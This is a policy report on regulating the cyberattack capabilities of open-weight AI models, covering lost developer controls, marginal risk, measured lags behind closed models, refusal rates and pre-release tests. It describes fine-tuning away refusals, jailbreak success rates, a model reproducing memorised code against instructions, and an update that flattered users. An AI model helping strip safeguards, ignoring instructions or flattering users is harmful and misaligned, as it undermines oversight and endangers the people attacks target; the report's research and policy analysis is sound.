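# Regulating AI cyberattack capabilities when models can be freely downloaded

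## What changes when a model can be downloaded

Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight AI model, which are the numbers it learned in training. A closed model's weights stay with its developer, and other people can use the model only through a service the developer controls. Both kinds of model can now help with cyberattacks by finding vulnerabilities (flaws in software), writing exploits (code that abuses those flaws) and carrying out some steps of an intrusion without human help. To limit such use, a government can give orders to the operator of a closed model. With an open-weight model, everyone running a copy is an operator, most of them are unknown, and neither the developer nor any authority can recall the copies.

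### Weights and degrees of openness

A language model turns an input into an output through a series of calculations, and its weights are the numbers that determine the results of those calculations. Developers run the model on vast numbers of examples, and a training procedure adjusts the weights until the outputs improve. This training is the expensive part of making a model. In August 2025 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, published two open-weight models under the name gpt-oss. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), training the larger one took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, which would be about 240 years on a single chip. The finished model is a file of about 65 gigabytes that runs on one H100. The smaller model needs only 16 gigabytes of memory, as much as many laptops have.

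Anyone who has the model file can also change the model, usually by fine-tuning, which means training it further on new examples. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) stress in *Beyond the Binary* that fine-tuning takes little money or effort.

People often call these models "open source", which is usually wrong. In software, the term means that the full code is available under a licence with few conditions. Most developers who publish weights keep back the training data and training code, and some attach restrictive licences; the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives Meta's Llama models as an example. The report describes seven levels of access, from models that outsiders cannot use at all, through apps and programming interfaces, to weights alone, and finally to weights, data and code free of restrictions. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy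 for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) places the critical threshold at the level where the weights become public. The difference between open-weight and fully open-source models matters a good deal to scientists, who cannot rebuild a model without its data and code, but it hardly matters to somebody planning an attack, because the weights are enough to run and alter the model.

### Where a model runs

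Most people use a closed model through its developer's own service, which sends their requests to the developer's servers. Once a model's weights are public, other companies can also run it for customers, which is called hosted inference. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes these dedicated hosts, which know what model each customer is using, from general cloud companies, which rent out machines where customers can install a model themselves. Users can also run the model on their own hardware, with no outside company involved. When others run the model in any of these ways, the developer does not see the requests by default, though it may be able to arrange some monitoring with a dedicated host.

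*Background*, a chapter of a 2024 report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, notes that large or heavily used models are more likely than small ones to run in commercial data centres. Regulators can therefore still approach the data centre operators, at least for the biggest models.

A developer can make a model free to download within days of first offering it through its own service. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. These dates come from UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Until the weights are published, such a developer has the same powers over its model as one that keeps its weights private.

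### The controls that a developer gives up

A developer can monitor how its model is used only when requests pass through its servers. OpenAI told NTIA that it had worked with Microsoft to find and disrupt several state-linked hacking groups that were using its GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 models. OpenAI argued that this would have been impossible with published weights, because the groups could have run the models on their own hardware. NTIA's *Geopolitical Considerations* notes, however, that the hackers chose closed models although open ones existed. Monitoring is also imprecise, because a request to search a program for flaws may come from its owner or from a thief, and Kapoor and colleagues doubted that developers could reliably tell the two apart. Once the weights are published, the only monitoring left is whatever hosting companies do, and there is none when the model runs on a private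 machine.

Developers of closed models also use filters, which are separate programs that block dangerous requests or answers. A developer who releases a model's weights can include filters, but users decide whether to run them, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) calls disabling them trivial. AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* says they still have some value against accidents and unsophisticated misuse.

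A developer that keeps its model closed can ask for proof of identity before opening an account, and can suspend the account later. Someone who runs a downloaded model on their own machine needs no account, so the developer can't ban them. A company that hosts the model for customers can ban one from its own servers, but that customer can then try a rival host or move to a private machine.

The developer of a closed model can correct it for every user at once. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI then restored the earlier version. The developer of an open-weight model can also publish a repaired version, but nobody has to install it, and Bengio and colleagues point out that companies that build the model into their products inherit its flaws. People who have the weights can also often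 use fine-tuning to remove the refusals that the developer trained into the model.

When a model can be downloaded, the control its developer loses most completely is the ability to withdraw it. Casper and colleagues compare the GPT-4o case with gpt-oss-120b, which users were downloading more than three million times a month from Hugging Face, the best-known hosting site for weights. Deleting the file from the site would stop many casual users and slow the model's spread, but existing copies would still work, and their owners could share them. Some releases never depended on a hosting site. The French company Mistral AI, for example, published its Mixtral 8x7B model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central operator. On the day OpenAI published the gpt-oss models, it acknowledged that attackers could retrain them for harm and that it would have no way to add protections or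 revoke access.

Closed models have some of these problems too. Users trick them into answering forbidden questions, and thieves could steal the weights. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, public case of such a theft, but they thought some developers' security was too weak to stop the most capable attackers. However, the developer of a closed model can still do something about a problem after discovering it.

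### What publication is good for

The clearest benefit is privacy, because a hospital or bank can run an open-weight model on its own machines without sending patients' or clients' data to outside companies. Suppliers also can't change or retire the model without the organization's consent.

Open models also tend to be cheap, including for attackers. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares prices on cyber tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model from the US company Anthropic, cost $12.50 a task, while the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro, from China, cost $0.28.

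Independent researchers need a model's weights to study how it operates internally. They also need them to repeat an experiment years later, when a closed developer may have retired the version in question. AISI uses open weights in part of its own safety research. Kapoor and colleagues add that tracing a model's biases to their source also requires the training data, which developers seldom publish.

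The argument that downloadable models increase competition is based on the cost of development. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to Bengio and colleagues, and a small firm or a university in a poor country cannot afford that. It can, however, adapt a published model, for instance to a language that the large companies neglect. Kapoor and colleagues expected more competition among firms that build on models, but little change in the concentrated market for chips.

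Defenders of computer systems benefit too. NTIA's *Public Safety* describes security teams that fine-tune open models to detect threats without sending sensitive data to a supplier, and that test their own networks by attacking them with tools real attackers might use. Experts disagree about whether this outweighs the help to attackers. Zhang doubts it, because defenders have to cover every route while an attacker needs only one working exploit, and because AI tools are still too unreliable for defenders to trust them fully in the systems most likely to be attacked. Nobody has good figures for the benefits as a whole. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of the economic effect of advanced open-weight models and had to reason by analogy from open-source software.

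### Marginal risk

Criminals had hacking tools long before they had language models, so a list of the harmful things a model can do does not establish how much harm its publication would add. Marginal risk is the risk a model adds beyond what existing tools and already published models allow. Kapoor and colleagues proposed to assess it in six steps:

1. Name the threat, and say who the attackers are and what resources they have.
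2. Establish how large the risk is without open models.
3. Establish what defences already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Ask how easily defenders could respond to the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Of seven earlier studies of misuse that they checked against this list, six left something out.

Kapoor and colleagues then applied the steps to the automated search for vulnerabilities. Attackers already had free toolkits such as Metasploit, and fuzzers, which feed software masses of odd inputs until something breaks. Defenders had similar tools, layered protection, and rewards for people who report flaws. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had used open models to automate this search, and they expected language models to improve defenders' tools as well. In February 2024 they concluded that the marginal risk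 was low.

Their sixth step needs re-examining today because their conclusion depended on the assumptions that stronger models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence, and that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. The first assumption now looks weak. In April 2026, AISI recorded some of the largest jumps in cyber capability since its testing began, in two closed models. The second may still hold for defenders with access to the best closed models, but only until open-weight models match them, a lag AISI put at four to seven months.

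NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report* (2024) adopted the same idea and made it stricter. NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it was greater with open weights than with closed ones, greater than the risk from smaller models and from other technology such as search engines, and greater than the risk from weights already in circulation.

Regulators can do little about models people have already downloaded, so it makes sense to judge a new model by the risk it adds to that of models already available. However, each release then raises the baseline for judging the next, and Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases can add up to a large one. If ten successive models each raised the risk by 5 per cent over the one before, each increase might look tolerable, but the total risk would have risen by 63 per cent. NTIA recognised this danger and denied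 that the existence of one unsafe model makes it wise to publish another, but it offered no rule for deciding when the total increase is too large.

### The American report of July 2024

President Biden had ordered the NTIA report in October 2023, and the agency drew on 332 public comments. *Policy Approaches* describes three options: restrict the publication of models, monitor them and prepare to act, or accept and even promote openness. Restriction might keep dangerous capabilities from criminals and rival states, but it would hamper research and might drive developers abroad. It would also achieve little if other countries kept publishing models, and some commenters argued that it would violate the constitutional protection of speech. NTIA chose monitoring because it found too little evidence either to justify restrictions at that time or to rule them out permanently.

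NTIA's *Recommendations* proposed that the government collect evidence, compare it with thresholds fixed in advance, and act when a model crossed them. Officials would track the "policymaking runway", NTIA's term for the time between a capability's appearance in closed models and its arrival in open ones. Possible responses included licensing before release, allowing public access only through hosted services, and requiring hosting sites to keep restricted weights off their platforms. NTIA admitted that the government lacked the capacity to monitor and respond to many of these risks, and that proof of danger might come only after a model had been released.

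The description of AI models in NTIA's 2024 report is now out of date. NTIA thought that AI might represent "a continuation of existing trends" in cybersecurity, and that its main near-term effect might be better phishing, the use of deceptive messages to steal passwords or money. It also described a world in which many American open models surpassed most closed models from other countries, so American restrictions would have covered many of the models that mattered. By July 2026, CAISI (2026) judged that GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai, had probably been the most capable open-weight model in the world at its release. President Trump had by then rescinded the order behind the NTIA report. The report's advice to keep measuring has held up better than the facts it was based on, as CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 show.

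### Where an authority can still act

- Before publication, developers and government institutes can test a model and build safeguards into it.
- Legislators can make such testing compulsory and decide how far open models are exempt.
- Export controls can forbid a developer to send weights abroad while it still holds the only copies.
- Hosting sites can remove files, developers can forbid uses in their licences, and governments can ban the use of particular models.
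- Governments can regulate the supply of compute, the hardware and processing that large models need for training and for running.
- Investigators can detect misuse and pursue the people behind it.
- Developers can give defenders early access to the strongest closed models, and software makers can speed up their patches, the updates that repair vulnerabilities.

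## How much attack capability is freely available, and how soon it arrives

The time available for any of these measures depends on the lag between closed and open-weight models, because only a few companies control a dangerous capability during that lag. For cyberattack skills, the main estimates of the lag range from four to seven months, so regulators and defenders have only a few months to study a new capability and prepare for it.

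### AISI's study of July 2026

AISI's first public study of the lag between closed and open-weight models covered DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM-5.2, each possibly the strongest open-weight model when it was released. AISI gave them two kinds of test, looked for closed models that had done about as well, and counted the months between the release dates.

One test consisted of 70 short tasks, each requiring a particular skill such as cryptography, breaking into a website, or reverse engineering (working out how a program operates without its source code). AISI grades the tasks by the experience a person would need. Eighteen suit a technically minded person from outside security, such as a data analyst, 25 need one to three years of security experience, 19 need three to ten years, and eight need more than ten. Each model had five attempts at every task, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the word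 fragments a language model reads and writes) per attempt.

GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older, at all four levels of difficulty. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. AISI used only 70 of its 96 tasks so that it could compare the results with those of earlier models. When it ran all 96 with a limit of 50 million tokens per task, GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro again scored closest to the same closed models.

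For the longer test, AISI's experts built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. The attacking model starts with access to the network and must complete a chain of 32 steps across about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the chain. Each model made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens.

On this test, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was just under seven months older. It matched the newer Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best models at cyber tasks even when new. V4-Pro's lag on long attacks was therefore greater than AISI's headline figure of four to seven months.

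AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so the gap seems to have narrowed. The evidence is better for short tasks than for long attacks, because AISI has only a few simulated networks for testing long attacks. When a model stalls, it is also hard to know whether it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or can't keep a long plan going. If the problem is planning, open-weight models could become better attackers simply because developers train them for longer programming and office jobs.

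The open-weight models were cheaper on long attacks too. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on the simulated network cost about $85 with either version of Opus, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On short tasks that Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 both solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. AISI ran the open-weight models through other companies, so actual costs may differ. V4-Pro's attack on the simulated network was also weaker, so comparing prices alone makes it look like better value than it was.

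AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models, and it thinks its results slightly understate what they can do. A determined attacker might put in that effort.

### Why Epoch AI's figure is higher

Epoch AI, a research group that measures progress in AI, estimated a slightly longer lag of six to seven months. The estimate appears in *Open-weight models*, a page that collects the group's findings, and is dated 16 October 2026. By then the leading open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index was GLM-5.3, which Z.ai had announced in August.

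AISI ran its own tests and kept short tasks and long attacks apart, while Epoch AI combines scores from many testers into a single index. In June, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the index drew on about fifteen benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks, most of which test how well a model can build exploits. AISI's low figure of four months comes from short tasks alone, whereas the index also includes simulated networks and the building of complete exploits, where open-weight models are further behind. Epoch AI's result is close to the seven months that AISI found for GLM-5.2 on its simulated network, but the estimates are not fully independent because the index includes AISI's tests.

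Timing may also have affected the figures. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model that was much better at building exploits than earlier models. A jump like this can lengthen a lag measured in months, because an open-weight model that falls just short of Mythos Preview is given the date of the best earlier closed model, even if it is much stronger than that model. For all these reasons, the two figures do not show that the lag grew between July and October.

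### The lag in general capability

By Epoch AI's measurements, open-weight models seem to be closer to the frontier in general capability than in cyberattacks. Between January and May 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on Epoch AI's general index. The gap was eight points, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, Epoch AI had put the lag at about three months.

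An American test of DeepSeek V3.1 in 2025 had a similar result. NIST, the standards agency that CAISI belongs to, reported that the model was furthest behind the best American models in software engineering and cyber tasks.

CAISI's later results reverse the order, with a shorter lag in cyber capability than overall. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) placed the model level with Opus 4.6 in cyber capability, a lag of four months, and level with GPT-5.2 overall, a lag of six months. CAISI combines results from several benchmarks using a method adapted from educational testing, which estimates both the difficulty of the tasks and the ability of the models. A model 400 points stronger on this scale has ten times the odds of solving a task, so it would solve about 91 per cent of the time a task at which the weaker model has an even chance.

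The choice of tests probably explains much of the disagreement. GLM-5.2 was almost level with the best closed models on high-school mathematics contests. It did far worse on a private CAISI test in which models rewrite programs in another programming language, scoring 42 per cent against 80 per cent for Mythos Preview. Most of the mathematics problems are public, so models may have seen some of them in training, and the best models all score close to 100 per cent. A general index that includes many such tests will show a short lag. A regulator would therefore be unwise to estimate the cyber lag from a general one, or to assume that the cyber lag is always longer.

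### Models that rarely refuse

The lag is an estimate of what models can do, but what an attacker can get from them also depends on how often they refuse. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks that the safety nonprofit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the same benchmark on it.

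CAISI's results were more mixed. GLM-5.2 refused most of the thirty requests that stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose, even when testers used publicly known tricks for getting round refusals. But it refused none of the ten tasks that required building an exploit step by step. The most likely explanation is that the model reacts to a stated bad purpose, and a request to build an exploit need not state one. V4-Pro sometimes refused AISI's short tasks, mainly in reverse engineering, but a few repeated attempts were enough to get past the refusals.

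Z.ai's next model was no more likely to refuse. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026), by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic, reports that simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time in simulated tests, and never worked against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in this comparison, but other testers also had little trouble getting Chinese open-weight models to comply.

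These differences make the lag a poor guide to how much capability is freely available. To measure the most the closed models could do, CAISI tested them with their outer safeguards, such as filters, switched off. The public gets these models with the safeguards on, and Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders. An attacker may therefore get more help from an open-weight model that is several months behind than from a better closed model that refuses. Defenders have had this experience too. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) mentions that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach after American models declined to help.

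The size of this effect depends on how well the closed models' safeguards work, and some work badly. According to The Next Web, the nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of ways to make Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5 answer forbidden requests of all kinds.

### Have open-weight models matched Mythos Preview?

AISI warned in July that its lag figure could not be used to predict whether open-weight models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview had made. Epoch AI estimated that this jump put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the earlier trend in cyber capability, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of three to thirteen months. If open-weight models had stayed four to seven months behind the earlier trend, they would have reached Mythos Preview's level between about March and June 2027.

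AISI's simulated network provides the longest series of comparable results. The Mythos Preview figures come from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) and from a May retest that Shah (2026) describes in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. The Kimi K3 figures come from the joint British and American assessment.

| Model | Average step reached, of 32 | Complete attacks in ten runs | Source |
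|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight, June 2026) | 11 | none reported | UK AISI / CAISI |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (closed, February 2026) | 16 | none | *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight, July 2026) | 17 | 1 | UK AISI / CAISI |
| Mythos Preview, first version (closed, April 2026) | 22 | 3 | *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* |
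| Mythos Preview, newer version (closed, May 2026) | not given | 6 | Shah |
| Most capable American models (closed, as of July 2026) | 28.5 | 6 and 7 | UK AISI / CAISI |

Kimi K3 was slightly better than Opus 4.6, a model five months older, and clearly worse than Mythos Preview. It did complete one full attack, which no model had done before April.

Kimi K3 was further behind at building exploits. ExploitBench, a benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. A model can reach up to 16 milestones for each flaw. Early ones include crashing the program, and the last is running code of the attacker's choice, which can give control of the target. In the UK AISI / CAISI test, Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent. Mythos Preview had scored 57 per cent in CAISI's earlier test. Kimi K3 never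 reached the last milestone, while the most capable models reached it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

On 17 September CAISI published an assessment of GLM-5.3 which, according to Fasano and colleagues, found it to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports that in a test Japan's AI Safety Institute published on 30 October, GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing exploits. Fasano and colleagues write that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, can build complete exploits by itself, and that models of similar capability "have now arrived". Epoch AI also got working exploits from GLM-5.3 in a study of software patches.

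The security company Irregular has tested all three recent Chinese models on long attacks. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that GLM-5.2 solved none of the scenarios in CyScenarioBench, the company's set of simulated multi-stage attacks. It often explored the target or got through an early stage but went no further. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes Kimi K3 as much more reliable over long attacks, though it had no confirmed success on a harder set of open-ended research tasks. GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 scenarios at least once, as Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*. This was Irregular's best result for an open-weight model, but AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) notes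 that GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models.

Epoch AI lists the closed models' scores on the same benchmark, which allows a rough comparison with Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview completed 29 per cent of its runs and Claude Opus 4.8 completed 17 per cent. GLM-5.3 would have completed only 23 per cent of its runs even if it had succeeded every time in its three scenarios. If the scenarios and conditions were the same, it had not caught up with Mythos Preview.

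Epoch AI's lag estimate of six to seven months fits this conclusion. It would put GLM-5.3, announced in August 2026, level with the frontier models of January or February, before Mythos Preview appeared. On this evidence, GLM-5.3 can build complete exploits, the main ability that set Mythos Preview apart, but does not match its overall performance. That is still faster progress than the old trend implied. Even an open-weight model that matched Mythos Preview would not have reached the frontier, because Anthropic had released the slightly stronger Mythos 5 in June. As of early December 2026, no government test of Moonshot AI's newer Kimi K3.1 appears to be public.

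### From tests to real attacks

A simulated network leaves out much of what makes a real attack difficult. The Last Ones has no security staff or active defensive software, and a model is not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI's experts also planted the flaws and made sure there was a path through the network. UK AISI / CAISI concluded from Kimi K3's one complete run that the model can attack small, weakly defended company networks without human help, if someone tells it to and gives it a way in. TechInformed points out that the run does not establish how reliably the model could attack real corporate networks.

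ExploitBench is even narrower because it covers only one piece of software. It also gives the model both the flawed program and the patch that fixes it, so the model does not have to find the flaw. A high score suggests a risk to anyone who is slow to install updates, but it provides little evidence about attacks on undiscovered flaws.

Finding flaws and exploiting them are different skills, and headlines have confused them. SecureWorld's *Alert* reported that GLM-5.2 had "just matched Mythos on bug-finding", which is consistent with its much lower score for exploits. Mythos Preview's lead in finding flaws may never have been large. According to the security start-up AISLE, cited by Epoch AI, even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. When the maintainers of curl, a widely used and heavily checked program for transferring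 data, tried Mythos Preview, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Companies that used Mythos Preview did report many more flaws than before, but they were spending much more on the search. Epoch AI knew of no public benchmark for finding flaws in source code that was still hard enough to separate the best models. The published lags therefore apply mostly to building exploits and carrying out attacks.

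A model's memory of public code can also inflate its scores on tests of flaw-finding, but would not help an attacker find an unknown flaw in private software. Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80 per cent of the successful runs Irregular examined, the model used code it remembered from training, according to Pogorelec. A model that remembers the original program can detect what has changed, even without internet access. Irregular then told GLM-5.3 not to reproduce remembered code, but it repeatedly did so. Closed models also rely on memory in this way, so their scores may be as distorted as those of open-weight models.

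In other respects, the tests may understate the danger. Attackers can choose weak targets and try repeatedly. A model that completes an attack in one run out of ten has about a 65 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent runs, although on a real network the failures might alert the defenders. The tests also measure models working alone. A person with some experience could take over where a model stalls, and together they could get further than either would separately.

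## Tests and safeguards before a model is published

Outside testers usually test an open-weight model after its weights are public, when a bad result can only serve as a warning. The developer can run the same tests earlier, while it can still change the model, delay its release or keep the weights private. The developer can also try to build safeguards into the weights, because every copy will have them until someone removes them.

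### Testing what an attacker could make of the model

Developers of open-weight models used to estimate the risk of misuse mainly by measuring how often the finished model refused dangerous requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) object in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that this tests only the released version, which a determined attacker will alter before using. The test is reasonable for a closed model, because attackers have to use it with its safeguards in place.

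Researchers call such alteration tampering. Fine-tuning is the best-studied method, but editing weights directly, merging models or compressing them can also weaken safeguards. According to Casper and colleagues, people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

Testers begin an assessment by choosing which attackers to consider, because the result depends on how much skill, money and time they assume those attackers have. Zhang complains that developers often leave these assumptions unstated, and proposes describing each attacker by six attributes: technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Developers would commit to the description before testing, much as medical researchers register their analysis plan before a trial.

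*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) sorts attackers more simply, into ordinary users who rely on published tricks, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams, and groups with resources comparable to an AI developer's. Publication makes a model available to all four at once, and the stronger groups can equip the weaker ones. For example, a professional team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download. An assessment that assumes ordinary users have only the original model will therefore underestimate what they can do.

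The testers next remove the safeguards and try to raise the model's skill as far as the chosen attacker could. They can score the altered model on automated tasks, ask specialists to probe it, or run uplift trials, which compare how well people do with and without the model's help. They estimate the marginal risk by comparing the results with those of models and tools already available to anyone.

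The developer then has to decide whether to publish the model. Zhang cites the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

In August 2025, OpenAI published an assessment of this kind by Wallace and colleagues alongside the gpt-oss models, covering biology and cybersecurity. The researchers assumed an attacker with machine learning expertise, good training software, the ability to collect specialised data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. This attacker could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could train the published one much further.

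The researchers first trained the larger gpt-oss model to comply with unsafe requests, until it refused almost none and still did as well as before on general tests. They then tried to make it a better hacker by having it practice on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, competition puzzles in which the solver breaks into a specially prepared program to find hidden text. The model could use a set of security tools and search the web, but the researchers blocked sites that contained solutions. They saved the professional-level challenges for the final test, which also included five simulated networks, four easy and one of medium difficulty.

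After the extra training, gpt-oss scored slightly higher on the professional challenges, but the difference was within the margin of error, and every version scored below o3, one of OpenAI's closed models. No model, including o3, succeeded on the simulated networks without hints. Wallace and colleagues tried several other ways to raise gpt-oss's scores, such as training it on a stronger model's successful solutions, but none added more than four percentage points. They estimate that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve three quarters of the professional set. A well-funded attacker could afford that many attempts when searching public code for flaws, but making them on a live network would probably expose the attacker.

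Removing the model's refusals did not change its cybersecurity results because the original model had never refused any of the cyber tests. Web search also helped little, because the model did not try it in 74 per cent of cases. Most of its failures had little to do with hacking and came from managing its time badly, mishandling its tools and giving up too early on promising approaches. OpenAI had already trained it extensively in these general skills, so further hacking practice added little.

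Wallace and colleagues' comparison of gpt-oss with other models was weaker for cybersecurity than for biology. In biology, they compared it with three leading Chinese open-weight models, but did not fine-tune those models in the same way, which probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was. In cybersecurity, they compared it only with o3, so they did not measure how much gpt-oss added to what hackers could already download. They argued instead that its cyber capability was low in absolute terms, since OpenAI rated o3 well below "High", which OpenAI's internal rules define as the level at which a capability significantly increases the risk of severe harm.

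That was a fair argument for publishing gpt-oss, though OpenAI was judging its own product and the researchers admit that they may have missed some of its potential. They had little practice material, with no previously unknown flaws in real software, and their tools were simple. The result is also weak evidence about later models. In August 2025 gpt-oss failed on every simulated network it attempted unaided, but within a year Kimi K3 had completed AISI's 32-step attack.

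### Worst-case tests since gpt-oss

Few developers have followed OpenAI's example. When Casper and colleagues published their review in early 2026, they knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported testing a maliciously fine-tuned version before release.

In July 2026 the American company Thinking Machines released two open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. According to its paper *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, the company fine-tuned both to comply with harmful requests and found that they were still no more capable in cyber tasks than existing open-weight models. Four outside organisations also tested Inkling, and one, FAR.AI, examined its cyber and weapons-related abilities. Thinking Machines published the weights because they seemed unlikely to add material risk beyond that of models people could already download. The company describes training the models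 to comply, which is the first half of OpenAI's method, but not training them to attack better.

The second half may matter more now than it did for gpt-oss. Z.ai states in its model card for *GLM-5.3* that the model has the same base as GLM-5.2 and that all of its improvement came from post-training, the stage in which a developer refines a model after its main training on text. By Z.ai's figures, the score on ExploitBench rose from 24 to 54 per cent. GLM-5.3 also solved 105 of the 869 exploit-building tasks in ExploitGym within two hours each, compared with 29 for GLM-5.2.

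Since June, anyone with enough computing power and skill could have tried something similar with the published weights of GLM-5.2. Z.ai has not said what its training cost, and few attackers could match its staff. But a test of GLM-5.2 that only removed its refusals would have missed most of this potential. The finding that extra training hardly improved gpt-oss at hacking does not hold for every model. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers test again whenever they change a model's training data, post-training, tools or form of release. The GLM-5.3 model card reports scores only for the model as released, not for a version that an adversary has altered.

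### Trained refusals

The most common built-in safeguard is training a model to decline harmful requests. This stops casual misuse but leaves the model's underlying knowledge in place, which is why OpenAI's researchers could remove gpt-oss's refusals without making it less capable. Tse and colleagues add that businesses can also erode refusals unintentionally when they fine-tune a model on ordinary data. Thinking Machines concludes that refusals are not a durable safeguard for an open-weight model.

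Models are often published without safeguards against cyber misuse because developers want them to help with legitimate security work. Both gpt-oss and GLM-5.2 carried out offensive test tasks without anyone having to remove a safeguard.

### Filtering the training data

A developer can also remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. In the most thorough public test, reported in *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained a series of models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, some on ordinary data and others on data without texts on dangerous biology. The stricter version of their filter removed every document flagged by a list of keywords, between 8 and 9 per cent of the total. The other version used a small classifier to check the flagged documents and keep the harmless ones. Running the classifier took less than 1 per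 cent of the computing power used for training.

The filtered models did as well as the others on general tests but much worse on questions about dangerous biology. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach them the missing material by fine-tuning them on about 300 million tokens of it, in 10,000 steps (each step is one adjustment of the weights). The filtering withstood this retraining, which was more than ten times as much as safeguards added after training withstood.

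This durability is less impressive when measured by the cost of an attack. The attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips. Casper and colleagues note that an attack of thousands of steps may cost only tens of dollars, so the main obstacle would have to be finding suitable training material, and nobody knows how hard that is. The models were also small, and the tests measured knowledge of facts, which is only part of what a biological attack would require.

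Filtering also fails when the user supplies the missing information. The filtered models answered questions about dangerous biology well when given a scientific abstract that contained the answer. O'Brien and colleagues could prevent this with circuit breaking, a kind of training that scrambles a model's internal processing of a chosen subject. But when they both fine-tuned the models and supplied the abstract, none of the defences worked.

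Other developers have had mixed results from filtering training data. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed information about weapons of mass destruction from the training data of models at Anthropic. This cut the models' accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities by a third, measured relative to random guessing, and left useful abilities intact. For gpt-oss, OpenAI roughly halved the amount of text it used from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, a closed model trained without this reduction, and found no real difference in biological ability. This may be because OpenAI only reduced the biology text and didn't remove it all.

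### Why filtering suits cyber less well

All of these experiments dealt with biology or weapons, where much of the danger lies in specific facts. Thinking Machines cites protocols, conditions and reagents, which a model learns from particular documents and could hardly work out by general reasoning. Finding a flaw in a program depends much more on skill. The model has to read code closely, guess where the programmer made a mistake, and test the guess. Defenders need this skill to repair flaws as much as attackers need it to exploit them, and a model can acquire it from ordinary programming.

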